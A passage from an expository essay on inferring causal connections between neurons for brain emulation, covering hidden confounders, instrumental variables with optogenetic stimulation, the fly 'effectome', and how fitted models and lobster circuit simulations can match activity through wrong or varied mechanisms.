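Many other circuits fit the same data. Suppose H drives A as before, A drives B with weight $w$, and H drives B with weight $1-2w$, with B's private noise adjusted to keep its variance at 2. Every $w$ between about −0.37 and 1.37 then produces the same recordings, so we can't even determine from them whether A excites or inhibits B.

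The hidden cause can be something other than a neuron. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* (Pospisil, Aragon and colleagues, 2024) lists several candidates in the fruit fly: input from sensory nerves and from the ventral nerve cord (the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord), neuropeptides that calcium imaging doesn't show, and movements of the brain that disturb many cells' signals at once. It adds that nobody can directly test whether anything is missing, even when a recording seems to cover a whole nervous system.

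### Seeing and doing

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation that distinguishes observing A from setting it, which separates these two circuits. $P(B \mid A = x)$ is the distribution of B when an observer sees A at $x$, and $P(B \mid do(A = x))$ is its distribution when someone sets A to $x$. In the shared-input circuit, seeing A at 2 raises the expected next value of B to 1, because H is probably high when A is high. Setting A to 2 leaves B's expected next value at 0. In the direct circuit, B's expected next value is 1 whether A is seen at 2 or set to 2.

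Pearl defines an intervention as setting a variable to a fixed value, in place of the equation that normally determines it, and leaving all the other equations alone. The philosopher James Woodward explains causation in terms of interventions. Roughly, A causes B if some intervention on A would change B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* reviews the objection that this is circular because intervening is itself a kind of causing. The usual reply is that testing whether A affects B requires causal knowledge about the intervention, such as where the light goes, but doesn't require already knowing whether A affects B.

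Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, prove that the two-circuit problem is general. For any causal model, another model produces exactly the same observations but predicts different results under intervention. If the variables depend on one another at all, the proof constructs this second model by having one hidden variable drive all the recorded ones, with no connections among them, as in the shared-input circuit. Even a seemingly complete passive recording cannot rule out such a model without further assumptions.

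Even when every neuron is recorded, passive data can also fail to show which neuron influences which. One of Bareinboim and colleagues' examples amounts to a chain of three neurons, each of which copies the one before it with occasional errors. A chain running in the opposite direction gives the same statistics. If each copy fails 10% of the time, switching on the original first neuron makes the third active 82% of the time, but if the chain is reversed, the third stays at its usual rate of 50%. Timing normally settles the direction, since causes come before effects. It may not help with calcium imaging at a few frames a second, because a signal can cross many synapses between frames.

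Delivering light to a neuron is usually a weaker intervention than Pearl's, because the light adds to the neuron's existing inputs instead of replacing them. Statisticians call this a soft intervention, and they call one that fixes the variable outright a hard intervention. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), causal claims depend in part on this difference. Either kind distinguishes the two circuits above, but soft interventions need more statistical care because H still influences A while the light is on.

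### Assumptions that can make passive data enough

Bareinboim and colleagues say explicitly that their theorem still allows researchers to learn causes from observation. It shows that doing so requires some assumption from outside the data.

The most direct remedy is to record the hidden neuron, H, though not necessarily in the same session as both A and B. If separate sessions record A with B, A with H, and H with B, together they provide every covariance among the three cells. Regressing B on both A and H then correctly gives A a weight of 0 and H a weight of 1. This works if the circuit behaves the same way in every session. *Recovering Sparse Neural Connectivity from Partial Measurements* develops a method for combining sessions that each cover a different subset of neurons, though the method also involves stimulating some cells in each session. The paper reports that the best stimulation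 strength depends on the fraction of neurons recorded.

A second assumption concerns the shape of the noise. *Causal Inference by Identification of Vector Autoregressive Processes with Hidden Components* (2014) proves that non-Gaussian noise can make a class of linear time-series models uniquely identifiable even when some components are hidden. For example, suppose that H and A's private noise are each either +1 or −1, with equal probability. In the shared-input circuit, subtracting half of A from the next value of B leaves a remainder whose variance is 1 when A is 2 or −2, and 2 when A is 0. If A instead drove B directly, with independent noise added, the remainder's variance would be the same for every value of A, so enough data would distinguish the circuits.

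However, a direct circuit in which B's noise was larger whenever A was at 0 would match the shared-input recordings exactly. So the method depends on the noise being additive as well as non-Gaussian. Spikes are not Gaussian, but it's less clear that noise in real neurons adds to a linear response. The sum of many small hidden inputs also tends towards a Gaussian.

Knowing the wiring can also help. If every route from H to B passes through recorded cells, including those cells in the regression removes H's influence. But the researcher has to be confident that no other route exists, even one that wiring diagrams don't show, such as neuropeptide signaling.

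### Random stimulation as an instrumental variable

An instrumental variable is a random outside push that reaches the target neuron only through the source neuron. Economists developed the method for cases where they couldn't run a controlled experiment. It suits optogenetics because the experimenter chooses the push.

Let $s(t)$ be a random signal that controls the light on A, and write B's next value as

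$$B(t+1) = \beta A(t) + u(t)$$

where $\beta$ is the effect of A on B, and $u$ contains everything else that influences B, including H. Taking the covariance of both sides with $s$ gives

$$\mathrm{cov}(s, B) = \beta\,\mathrm{cov}(s, A) + \mathrm{cov}(s, u)$$

with B measured one step after $s$. A random number generator produced $s$, so $s$ is independent of H and of all the noise, and the last term is zero. That leaves

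$$\beta = \frac{\mathrm{cov}(s, B)}{\mathrm{cov}(s, A)}$$

H has dropped out, although nobody recorded it. The formula uses only the part of A's activity that the light caused.

Suppose $s$ has variance 1 and adds directly to A's activity:

| Quantity | Shared-input circuit | Direct circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Covariance of $s$ with A | 1 | 1 |
| Covariance of $s$ with B one step later | 0 | 0.5 |
| Instrumental estimate | 0 | 0.5 |
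| Ordinary regression of B on A, same data | 0.33 | 0.5 |

The bottom row shows that stimulating A is not enough if the analysis ignores the stimulus, because ordinary regression still mixes the variation in A caused by H with the variation caused by the light. $s$ would need a variance of 18, nine times A's natural variance, to reduce the false effect from 0.33 to 0.05.

The division by $\mathrm{cov}(s,A)$ matters because light rarely controls a neuron completely. Lepperød, Stöber and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring causal connectivity from pairwise recordings and optogenetics*, give the example of a pulse that raises a neuron's chance of firing from 0.2 to 0.3. The pulse adds a tenth of a spike on average, so treating every pulse as one added spike would underestimate the neuron's effect tenfold.

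The instrumental estimate is less precise than passive regression, but passive regression is centered on the wrong answer, 0.5. With 1,000 samples from the shared-input circuit, the standard error is about 0.045 for the instrumental estimate and 0.027 for passive regression. If the light moved A only a tenth as much, the instrumental standard error would rise to 0.45, and bringing it back to 0.045 would take 100 times as much data.

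### How the method fails

Lepperød and colleagues list the conditions a valid instrument must meet. It must affect the source neuron, affect the target only through the source, and share no causes with the target. They add a technical condition, which a linear response satisfies. The list closely resembles Woodward's conditions for an intervention, except that Woodward requires the intervention to take over the source neuron completely.

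Off-target light breaks the second condition. Suppose the light in the shared-input circuit also drives a neighbouring cell C as strongly as it drives A, and C drives B with weight 0.4. Then $\mathrm{cov}(s,B)$ is 0.4, so the formula gives 0.4 for A's effect on B, although the true effect is zero. More data would make this estimate more precise but would not remove the error.

This is hard to avoid with one-photon light delivered through a fibre. Lepperød and colleagues calculated that the light's intensity falls roughly with the square of the distance, while the number of neurons at a given distance grows with the square. These effects would cancel if a neuron's response were proportional to the light it received, but the response saturates. By the formula they used, cutting strong light a hundredfold reduces the current in a cell only about fivefold, so the total activation is greater 500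 micrometres from the fibre than 100 micrometres from it. They also found that total scaled activity rose with distance in published recordings from an experiment in which researchers gradually withdrew an optical fibre.

The signal can also reach B without passing through any stimulated neuron, for example if the animal sees the flash or the light warms the tissue. If an experimenter fires the laser only when the animal is sitting still, $s$ is no longer independent of the brain's state, which violates the third condition.

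As with the fully recorded neuron of the previous section, driving several cells with one shared signal reveals only their combined effect on B, so each cell needs its own random signal. For that case, Pospisil and colleagues give the general formula

$$W = \mathrm{cov}(Y_{t+1}, L_t)\,\mathrm{cov}(X_t, L_t)^{-1}$$

where $L$ holds the laser signals, $X$ the activity of the stimulated neurons, and $Y$ the activity of all recorded neurons one step later. This can even untangle light that spills from one target onto another, as long as there are at least as many independent lasers as stimulated neurons and the experimenter records every neuron the light affects. Spillover onto an unrecorded cell still biases the answer.

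### Direct and total effects

A valid instrument measures the total effect of A on B, and A may affect B by more than one route. Suppose A excites B directly with weight 0.5 and also excites an inhibitory cell C with weight 1, and C inhibits B with weight −0.5. Over a period long enough for both routes to act, the two effects cancel. The instrumental estimate is then 0, which is correct for the total effect but would be badly wrong as the connection weight from A to B in an emulation. If a drug silenced C, A would drive B with its full weight of 0.5, and an emulation with no connection from A to B would miss this.

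Lepperød and colleagues choose to estimate the total effect, which they define as how much one extra spike in the source changes the target's probability of firing. They argue that this is often the useful quantity, but say that, as far as they know, nobody has worked out how to recover the direct effect from it.

In a linear network, there are two ways to separate direct effects from indirect ones. The first uses timing. A direct effect arrives after one synaptic step and an indirect one after two or more, so measuring B exactly one step after a random perturbation of A isolates the direct connection. Pospisil and colleagues do this, then compute the indirect effects by multiplying the matrix of direct effects by itself. The method requires recordings about as fast as the synapses, and their simulations used one-millisecond steps.

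The second way needs no fine timing but requires stimulating and recording every neuron. If $W$ is the matrix of direct weights and $T$ is the matrix of total effects after sustained stimulation of each neuron in turn, then $T = (I - W)^{-1}$, so $W = I - T^{-1}$. This calculation can give wrong weights if even one neuron is left out. In the example above, without recordings of C, it adds the effect of the route through C to the connection from A to B and gives a "direct" weight of 0. An estimated effect is therefore direct only relative to the neurons included in the analysis.

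### A test on simulated optogenetics

Lepperød and colleagues tested how badly standard methods fail when light stimulates many cells at once, and whether an instrumental variable could correct the errors. They had no suitable recordings from real circuits with known connections, so they used simulated spiking neurons. Konrad Kording is an author of both this paper and the one by Haspel and colleagues, so the study is not independent of the advocates of perturbation described earlier.

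Because the light strikes many cells at once, it can't serve as the instrumental variable. The method instead uses the refractory period, the few milliseconds after a spike when a neuron can't fire again. If a pulse arrives while a cell is refractory, that cell doesn't respond, but its neighbours respond as usual. Comparing the target's activity after pulses when the cell was refractory with its activity after pulses when the cell could fire isolates that cell's contribution. The method requires that whether a cell fired one or two milliseconds before a pulse is close to random.

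In the smallest simulation, light drove two neurons, only one of which was connected to a third neuron, the target. All three also received slow shared background input. A cross-correlation histogram, which measures how often the target fires shortly after a given cell, indicated an effect from the unconnected cell, as did ordinary regression. The refractory instrument converged on the true strength of the real connection but gave the unconnected cell a slightly negative effect. This error arose because the background input influenced both whether a cell had just fired and whether the target was about to. Subtracting the target's activity just before each pulse, a correction economists call difference in differences, removed most of the error and brought the estimate for the unconnected cell close to zero.

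They then simulated networks of 200 neurons, half excitatory and half inhibitory, and stimulated five cells. When shared input was moderate, the corrected instrument had lower errors on excitatory connections than the cross-correlation method, though its errors grew with stronger shared input. The cross-correlation method seemed to improve with strong shared input, but only because its estimates all shrank towards zero, and it still distinguished connected pairs from unconnected ones poorly. Across another 480 networks of varying size, connection strength and stimulation strength, the corrected instrument had significantly lower errors on excitatory connections than all the other estimators.

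The method did less well in several other tests. It needed around a million pulses to converge, which would take about 14 hours at the average spacing the team used. Errors grew as the light reached a larger share of the network. When the team gave simulated cells a realistic spread of light intensity, errors also rose with network size, and the estimates from simpler methods mostly reflected how readily each cell responded to light, regardless of its connections. For inhibitory connections, ordinary regression with the same baseline correction did better than the instrument, probably because an inhibitory input has a visible effect only when the target is about to fire.

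The team concludes that the method suits small or sparsely connected circuits, or experiments that stimulate perhaps ten cells, but not dense stimulation of the mammalian cortex. The method also treats each pair of neurons separately and assumes that neurons are roughly linear, an assumption the team describes as largely untested. For an emulation, the most useful result may be that when light stimulates many cells at once, the usual analyses can show connections that don't exist.

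### Estimating the fly's "effectome"

Pospisil and colleagues apply instrumental variables to a whole brain. They call the matrix of direct causal effects between neurons the effectome, because the connectome doesn't show how strongly one neuron affects another in the living animal. Their model has the same linear form as Ogino and colleagues' model, with the effectome as the connection matrix and the lasers as the experimenter's input. The noise can include hidden common inputs, because it may be correlated across neurons and over time in any way, as long as it is independent of the lasers.

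In a first simulation, two neurons had no connection but shared a slowly drifting input. Least squares estimated a strong connection between them, and more data did not correct the error. The instrumental-variable estimate converged to zero, the correct value. The team then simulated 121,327 neurons with weights proportional to synapse counts from the fly connectome, and stimulated one neuron while recording all the others. The instrumental-variable estimates were right on average but very noisy. Only about 0.01% of neuron pairs form a synapse, so nearly all of the true weights were zero, and small random errors on those zeros added up to most of the total error.

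Their remedy is to use the connectome as a prior, meaning an initial guess that the data can overrule. For each pair, the guess is proportional to the number of synapses, with a positive sign if the sending neuron is excitatory and a negative one if it is inhibitory. Pairs with no known synapse get a guess of zero and a very narrow range around it. For a single source neuron, the estimate is a weighted average:

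$$\hat w = \frac{N v\,\hat w_{IV} + \kappa\,\mu}{N v + \kappa}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2}$$

$\hat w_{IV}$ is the estimate from stimulation alone, $\mu$ is the anatomical guess, $N$ is the number of samples, and $v$ is the variance that the laser produces in the source neuron. $\sigma^2$ is the noise variance in the target, and $\gamma^2$ measures how far the true weight could plausibly be from the guess.

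Suppose two neurons have no known synapse between them, so $\mu = 0$, and let $v = 1$, $\sigma = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.01$. Then $\kappa$ is 10,000. After 100 samples, chance will often give an estimate of 0.1, which the prior shrinks to 0.001. If the connection is real and the anatomists missed it, the estimate still reaches 99% of the true value after a million samples. The prior therefore speeds up estimation without determining the final answer, although a wrong prior can bias the estimate for a long time.

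In the simulations, the error was at least ten times as large without the prior as with it, at every recording length. According to a figure caption in the same paper, the prior improved speed by several orders of magnitude. With the longest recordings, the estimates with the prior explained most of the variation in the true weights, while those without it were still too noisy to explain any.

These conditions were favourable. The team drew the true weights at random around the anatomical guess, from almost the same distribution that the estimator assumed, and chose the best settings for the prior in advance. They also tuned the laser's strength and the noise by hand to get reasonable convergence. They acknowledge that convergence is slow when the noise is high, the laser is weak or the neurons' dynamics are slow. Even with a completely wrong prior, the estimator still converged given enough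 data. Most of the gain comes from the pairs with no synapse, so it probably doesn't depend much on how well synapse counts predict synaptic strength.

Real neurons aren't linear, so Pospisil and colleagues also simulated neurons with more realistic membranes and synapses. In these simulations, the instrumental estimate converged on the Jacobian, the matrix of slopes that gives the effect of a small push on each neuron in the brain's current state. The slopes change with the state, so an emulation would need estimates in many states, or a nonlinear model that fits all of them. They leave this to future work, and describe the effectome as a first-order approximation that any full model would have to reproduce.

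They also propose an order of work, since nobody is likely to stimulate and record every neuron in a fly at once. They used the connectome to find the patterns of activity predicted to have the largest and longest-lasting effects. About 50 neurons account for 75% of each of the ten strongest patterns, and about 500 neurons for each of the next 90. An experimenter could study these small groups one at a time in genetically identical flies. But the thousandth pattern is still about a tenth as strong as the first, so a complete account would need a great many of them. The experiments would also require selecting the right sparse set of cells, recording their voltages, stimulating each one independently at the speed of their interactions, and matching each cell to the connectome. According to the 2024 paper, the technology for each of these steps existed, but nobody had yet combined them in a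 fly.

### When nobody knows which neuron the perturbation hit

The instrumental formula assumes that the experimenter knows which cells the perturbation reached. Several works from 2026 drop that assumption and infer the targets from the data. *SCOUT* (2026) estimates the causal connections and the unknown targets together, and allows feedback loops, which are common in the brain. It recovers the connections only up to a class of wiring patterns that the data cannot distinguish, and does not yet handle confounders. *Test-Time Learning of Causal Structure from Interventional Data* (2026) notes that the data can identify the targets uniquely if there are no hidden common causes. That condition is doubtful when some neurons are unrecorded.

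*Identifying Neural Source Dynamics from Unknown Local Interventions* (Mussabayeva, Sun and colleagues, 2026) relies on anatomy to get around this. It uses electroencephalography (EEG), in which electrodes on the scalp pick up mixtures of signals from many patches of cortex. Its simulations tried to recover the interactions among 12 patches from eight independent measurements, using a known map of how activity in each patch appears at the electrodes. The baseline experiments started by putting known patterns of activity into four patches. That activity never spread to the other eight, so repeating the experiments could never show how those eight affected the rest.

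The team then changed how one unknown patch responded to its inputs, by an unknown amount, for one time step. Subtracting the baseline response left a signal that spread from that patch. The team used the signal's first appearance at the electrodes to identify the patch, and its later course to work out how that patch affected the others. With eight such changes, the method recovered the interactions to within 10% in all 32 simulated systems, while methods that used only the baseline responses failed in all of them.

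The method assumes that each change affects only one patch and that the map from cortex to scalp is accurate. In a separate set of 80 systems, when one tenth of the change leaked into a neighbouring patch, the number of successes fell to 65, and four times as much data raised it only to 69. When the assumed skull conductivity was wrong, the method still identified every patch correctly, but the interactions it recovered were typically off by 11 to 28%.

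## Simulated circuits with known parameters, and real neurons that reach the same activity by different means

Nobody knows the true input-output functions of a living circuit, so nobody can check a model fitted to its recordings against them. Modellers choose the parameters of a simulated circuit, so they can check a fitted model against the true circuit. Several groups have done so, and they often find that the fitted model predicts the recordings well but has the wrong mechanism. Others have searched millions of simulated circuits to see how many could produce a given rhythm.

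### A model that remembers in the wrong way

Some neural circuits add up an input over time and hold the total as a memory. Qian, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2024), in *Partial observation can induce mechanistic mismatches in data-constrained models of neural dynamics*, simulated two networks that do this in different ways. One is a line attractor, in which one pattern of activity feeds back on itself just strongly enough to cancel its own decay, so it persists. The other is a feedforward chain, which passes the signal from one pattern to the next. No pattern in the chain lasts longer than a single neuron's activity would, so the memory survives only while the signal travels along the chain.

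They then recorded 5% of the neurons in each network and fitted a standard model with five hidden variables to each recording. Both fits reproduced the recorded activity very well, and both contained a single pattern that decayed more than 64 times as slowly as the next slowest. Neuroscientists have treated a ratio above 2 as the signature of a line attractor, for instance in a study of aggression and the hypothalamus. This criterion correctly identifies the line attractor network but also misclassifies the chain as one.

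The error is easiest to calculate when the recording contains only the last neuron of the chain. Suppose each neuron receives its predecessor's activity with weight 1, plus white noise of strength $\sigma^2$, and does not excite itself. Measure time in units of the neuron's own time constant, the time its activity takes to decay to 37%. A modeller who fits a one-neuron model to an endless recording will infer a self-excitation of

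$$\hat a = 1 - \frac{\sigma^2}{2V}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the last neuron's activity. The longer the chain, the more upstream noise reaches the last neuron, so $V$ grows and $\hat a$ approaches 1:

| Neurons in the chain | True self-excitation | Fitted self-excitation | Fitted time constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.72 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.91 | 11 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.97 | 36 |

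Qian and colleagues prove a more general result. For any fixed number of recorded neurons, the fitted self-excitation of the recorded neuron next to the hidden part approaches 1 as the chain grows. A small model has too few neurons to contain a long chain, so it can only produce a long memory through self-excitation.

A direct push would expose the mistake. Three time constants after a push to the last neuron in the 100-neuron chain, that neuron would have kept 5% of the extra activity, while the fitted model would predict 77%.

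Qian and colleagues show that if the true network is a line attractor with symmetric connections, the fit recovers it even when only a small fraction of the cells is recorded. Partial recording does mislead the fit for networks that amplify signals by passing them forward, including some whose connections are built from only two or three patterns. Models fitted to nonlinear networks could also acquire limit cycles (self-sustaining oscillations) that the true network didn't have. All four fitting methods they tried on these networks gave the wrong long-term behaviour, and adding hidden units to the model to stand in for unrecorded cells did not fix it.

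Dinc, Shai and colleagues (2023) reported that one of those methods, the fast fitting method *CORNN*, robustly reproduced a network's attractors even when only a small fraction of its neurons were recorded. Their test networks performed tasks such as a three-bit flip-flop, which requires holding one of eight states in memory. In the tests by Qian and colleagues, the same method produced a false limit cycle with 5% of the neurons recorded. Both results can be true if the method finds attractors where they exist and sometimes also where they don't. In that case, finding an attractor in a fitted model is fairly weak evidence that the brain has one.

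Even a crude perturbation could help separate these mechanisms. *Inferring circuit mechanisms from sparse neural recording and global perturbation in grid cells* studied simulated circuits of grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves around. It proposed perturbing the whole circuit at once and measuring how the firing patterns of pairs of cells shift relative to each other. In the simulations, recordings from a handful of cells were then enough to tell recurrent circuits from feedforward ones, and to distinguish several recurrent mechanisms. According to the paper, this experiment can reveal more about the mechanism than complete knowledge of either the undisturbed activity or the connections.

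### Predicting a network's output from a fifth of its units

The most encouraging result for partial recordings comes from artificial networks. In *Reverse engineering neural networks from many partial recordings*, Arani, Triantafillou and Kording (2019) trained two networks to recognise handwritten digits, one with four hidden layers of 128 units and the other with seven hidden layers of 128 to 512 units. They recorded ten random subsets of units from one hidden layer, one subset at a time, together with all ten output units. They trained another network to predict the outputs from these recordings, replacing each missing value with that unit's average.

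Recording about 20% of a layer at a time gave nearly the same error as recording all of it. To keep the comparison fair, the team held the total amount of data constant, so recording more units meant showing fewer images. Recording many small subsets in turn could largely replace recording a large one, but a single small subset was not enough. Adding as much noise as randomly timed spikes would produce made little difference.

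The team predicted the network's outputs and did not try to recover its weights. They tested on images of the same kind as the training images, and did not switch off any units to see whether the predictions still held. A fifth of a layer's units can stand in for the whole layer because the units carry overlapping information, but that overlap also makes individual weights hard to estimate. The success is therefore probably encouraging for simulating the network but slightly discouraging for emulating it.

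Arani and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their networks were tiny and had no recurrent connections, and digits are unusually simple images. They also predicted the velocity of a monkey's hand from 172 neurons in its premotor cortex. The prediction improved with every increase in the number of neurons and showed no sign of levelling off. Kording later co-wrote the 2023 paper by Haspel and colleagues, which is far more pessimistic about passive data.

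### Errors with every cell recorded

Fits can also go wrong when the recording includes every cell, as Das and Fiete found in simulations of strongly recurrent circuits. They arranged neurons on a ring and gave each one the same profile of connections to the others, a central peak with a trough on either side. When the connections were strong, the ring generated its own activity patterns, and cells that merely shared a pattern looked connected. Fiete Lab's *The causal inference trap and digging out with far-out-of-equilibrium sampling* (2020) describes too many inferred connections as the usual result.

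A three-neuron circuit shows how a mismatch between a circuit and the model used to analyse it can create a false connection. Neuron A drives both B and C, which are not connected to each other. C responds at once and B one step later, so C appears to lead B. A's activity is 0, 1 or 2, with equal probability. B and C respond only when A's activity is 2, by rising from 0 to 1. B and C also each have independent noise with variance 0.05.

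An analyst who knows about the threshold can include it in the regression, and C then correctly gets a weight of 0. An analyst who assumes that neurons respond in proportion to their inputs fits a straight line through A's three levels, and the line misses part of B's response. C has the same threshold as B, so its activity contains the missing part, and the regression gives C a weight of

$$\frac{1/18}{1/18 + 0.05} = 0.53$$

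where 1/18 is the variance that the straight line fails to explain. An endless recording gives the same answer. Randomly stimulating C with a variance of 1 would reduce the false weight to 0.05, and using the stimulation signal as an instrumental variable would remove it.

The harm from such a mismatch depends on the correlations. If B and C had little input in common, the line would miss only a small part of A's influence.

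### Finding the hidden state but not its dynamics

Similar problems occur inside a single neuron. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley explained the spike of the squid giant axon with three hidden variables, called gates, that govern how far the sodium and potassium channels open. The sodium current depends on a fast gate $m$ and a slower gate $h$, and the potassium current depends on $n$. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) asked whether machine learning could rediscover these gates from simulated recordings.

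They generated 2,600 recordings of current and voltage and withheld the gates from the models during training. In some recordings they perturbed the simulated cell by injecting a chosen current, and in others by holding it at chosen voltages with a voltage clamp. After training, they fitted a translation from each model's internal state and the voltage to the true gates, and scored it with $R^2$, the fraction of variance explained. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than always guessing the average.

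For the fast gate under voltage clamp, the translation scored above 0.99 for the gate's value. The models' predictions of how fast the gate was changing at the same moments scored much lower, averaging 0.27, 0.30 and 0.11 for models with three, five and six internal variables. The correct equations, rewritten in different coordinates, scored 0.97 or more, so the evaluation method didn't cause the low scores. Two other kinds of machine-learning model showed the same gap.

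The first score was misleadingly high for two reasons. First, the voltage that the experimenter imposed was enough on its own to predict the gate with an $R^2$ of 0.976. Second, small errors in a fast variable become large errors in its rate of change. An error of $e$ in the estimate of a gate with time constant $\tau$ contributes an error of $e/\tau$ to its rate. If the error is 0.02 and the time constant is 0.1 milliseconds, this contribution is 0.2 per millisecond, or a fifth of the gate's full range every millisecond. Zang and colleagues found that other errors in the fitted dynamics sometimes cancel this one and sometimes add to it.

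New types of stimulation were harder still. Translating the state of the three-variable models gave a gate score of 0.995 on familiar types but only 0.38 on new ones. Six-variable models reached 0.84 on the new types.

They also compared two versions of a model for discovering equations, one with the experimenter's commands as an input and one without. On unfamiliar stimulation, both recovered the gates with scores of about 0.74. When predicting how the state changes under voltage clamp, the version with the commands scored 0.63 and the version without them scored −0.12, which is worse than always predicting the average. These results come from one simulated cell with fixed parameters, but they suggest that collecting perturbation data isn't enough, and that modellers also need to include the perturbation in the model and test the dynamics directly.

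### Twenty million versions of a lobster circuit

In the studies above, a fitting method picked one wrong model. Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how many different circuits could produce the same activity. They studied the pyloric rhythm, a repeating pattern of bursts that drives movements of the crustacean stomach. It is generated by a small cluster of neurons called the stomatogastric ganglion. Three groups of neurons burst in a fixed order, PD, then LP, then PY. The circuit's connections were already known, so it is a good system for studying what a wiring diagram doesn't determine.

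Their model has three cells, one for each group, and seven inhibitory synapses. They gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, from 0 to 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), and used five versions of the PD cell, five of the LP cell and six of the PY cell. Simulating every combination took several months and produced this result:

| Requirement | Circuits that met it | Share of all circuits |
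|---|---|---|
| None | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| All three cells burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 timing features within the range of 99 real lobsters | 452,516 | 2.2% |
| All 15 features within 10% of one chosen circuit | 207 to 633, depending on the circuit | about 0.001% to 0.003% |

The circuits that behaved like a lobster's varied widely in design. All 150 combinations of cells appeared among them, and six of the seven synapses took every strength from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. In one pair with nearly identical rhythms, all the conductances that the team plotted differed at least threefold. Even in groups of a few hundred circuits whose rhythms matched to within 10%, most synapses covered the full range.

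The rhythm did constrain some parameters. The synapse from LP to PY exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the matching circuits, and it is weak in real animals too. Fast, medium and slow rhythms also needed different versions of the PD cell, which sets the pace. This fits a later study, *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, which added a current controlled by neuromodulators to the same circuit model. In circuits of this kind, errors in a model's synapses perhaps matter less than errors in its cells' own channels.

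Prinz and colleagues compared circuits by the timing of their bursts and accepted those that fell within the range seen across 99 animals. Someone with complete voltage recordings from one lobster could probably rule out many of the 452,516 accepted circuits. The study therefore shows that the rhythm doesn't determine the parameters, but it doesn't rule out that a more detailed passive recording could. The model, which Prinz and colleagues call "semi-realistic", also simplifies the circuit by treating each cell as a single compartment, using one cell to represent several, and leaving out two cell types.

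A similar result appears in much simpler model circuits. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a search through circuits with 15 parameters. In one of its databases, all the circuits had bursts that started and ended in the same order, with similar timing, yet seven of the parameters each covered more than 94% of their permitted range.

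### The same cell with different channels

Simulations can show that different parameters can produce the same activity, but not that real animals have those parameters. In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich similarly questioned whether a database of models can adequately show how variable real circuits are.

The evidence from animals comes from identified neurons, which an experimenter can recognise in every member of a species. Prinz and colleagues cite measurements of individual currents showing that channel conductance density in the same identified neuron varied severalfold between animals. Some of that variation is presumably measurement error. They also cite experiments in which researchers changed the expression of one channel gene and the cell compensated by changing the density of other channels. This result is harder to explain by measurement error, and it suggests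 that cells adjust their channels towards a target level of activity and can reach it in several ways.

Modellers can now generate such cells in bulk. Brandoit, Ernst and colleagues (2025), in *Fast reconstruction of degenerate populations of conductance-based neuron models from spike times*, describe a method that takes a list of spike times and returns as many matching neurons as the user wants, within milliseconds. It summarises all of a cell's channels in three numbers, which measure their combined feedback on the voltage at the firing threshold over fast, slow and very slow timescales:

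$$g_{\text{DIC}} = S\,\bar g$$

$\bar g$ lists the conductances of the cell's channels, and the matrix $S$, which follows from the model's equations, weights each channel's contribution to each timescale. DIC stands for dynamic input conductance. A common model of stomatogastric neurons has seven types of voltage-dependent channel, so three equations leave at least four degrees of freedom. The method sets some conductances at random and solves for the rest. A neural network trained on a million simulated cells predicts the slow and very slow DICs from the spikes. The fast DIC only has to be negative enough for the cell to fire on its own.

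The generated cells often fire almost alike even though their conductances differ severalfold. Across 500 test populations of simulated cells, the typical error in the rate of steady firing was about 0.5 spikes per second. Some firing patterns carry more information than others. The method's average error on the slow number was 0.80 for bursting cells and 4.65 for steadily firing cells, because many combinations of the slow and very slow numbers produce the same steady firing.

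The method assumes that the modeller already knows which channels the cell has and how they open and close, so the real ambiguity is larger than the generated populations show. It also uses only spikes, and Brandoit and colleagues note that it cannot reproduce some features of the voltage between them. The simulated training cells received no input current, so the cells in a generated population match in their firing without input, but the procedure doesn't require them to match in their responses to perturbations.

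### Whether any matching circuit will do

One could also use these results to argue for passive recording. If hundreds of thousands of parameter sets produce a normal rhythm, and lobsters differ severalfold in their channels, then the exact values can't matter much, and an emulation could use any set that matches the recorded activity. Haspel and colleagues accept part of this argument, since they would draw each simulated worm's parameters from a distribution measured across many animals.

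I think the argument works for a modeller who only wants the normal rhythm under normal conditions. Beyond that it depends on what "matching" covers. Consider two cells that each have a total potassium conductance of 10 units, divided between channel types A and B. Cell 1 has 8 units of A and 2 of B, and cell 2 has 2 of A and 8 of B. Each also has an inward conductance of 2 units. Potassium pulls the voltage towards −80 millivolts and the inward conductance pulls it towards +50, so the resting voltage is

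$$V = \frac{-80\,(g_A+g_B) + 50\,g_{\text{in}}}{g_A+g_B+g_{\text{in}}}$$

Suppose that both cells fire above −50 millivolts.

| Condition | Cell 1 | Cell 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | −58 mV | −58 mV |
| Injected current of 60 units | −53 mV | −53 mV |
| A neuromodulator closes half of the A channels | −48 mV, fires | −56 mV, silent |
| Ten degrees warmer | −48 mV, fires | −56 mV, silent |

The last row assumes that warming triples the inward conductance and B but raises A by only 50%. This halves A relative to everything else, so warming has the same effect on the voltage as the neuromodulator. Different channels respond differently to temperature, but these numbers are invented.

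Injecting current can't distinguish the cells, so an emulation that only had to reproduce responses to injected current could use either one. A passive recording could distinguish them if it happened to include warm and cold days, because the weather would change the temperature in place of an experimenter. But the recording would need to cover every condition the emulation is supposed to handle, and an animal may never encounter some of those, such as a new drug.

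A change of input can also reveal differences between cells that behave alike. Two of the LP cells in the simulations by Prinz and colleagues fire steadily when isolated. After strong inhibition, one fires a burst that stops by itself, and the other keeps firing until the next inhibition arrives. Only two of their listed conductances differ. The cell that stops has a potassium current that calcium switches on, which the other lacks, and slightly more of a current that opens when the voltage falls. The potassium current probably explains the behaviour, since calcium builds up during a burst and would turn on this current, ending the burst.

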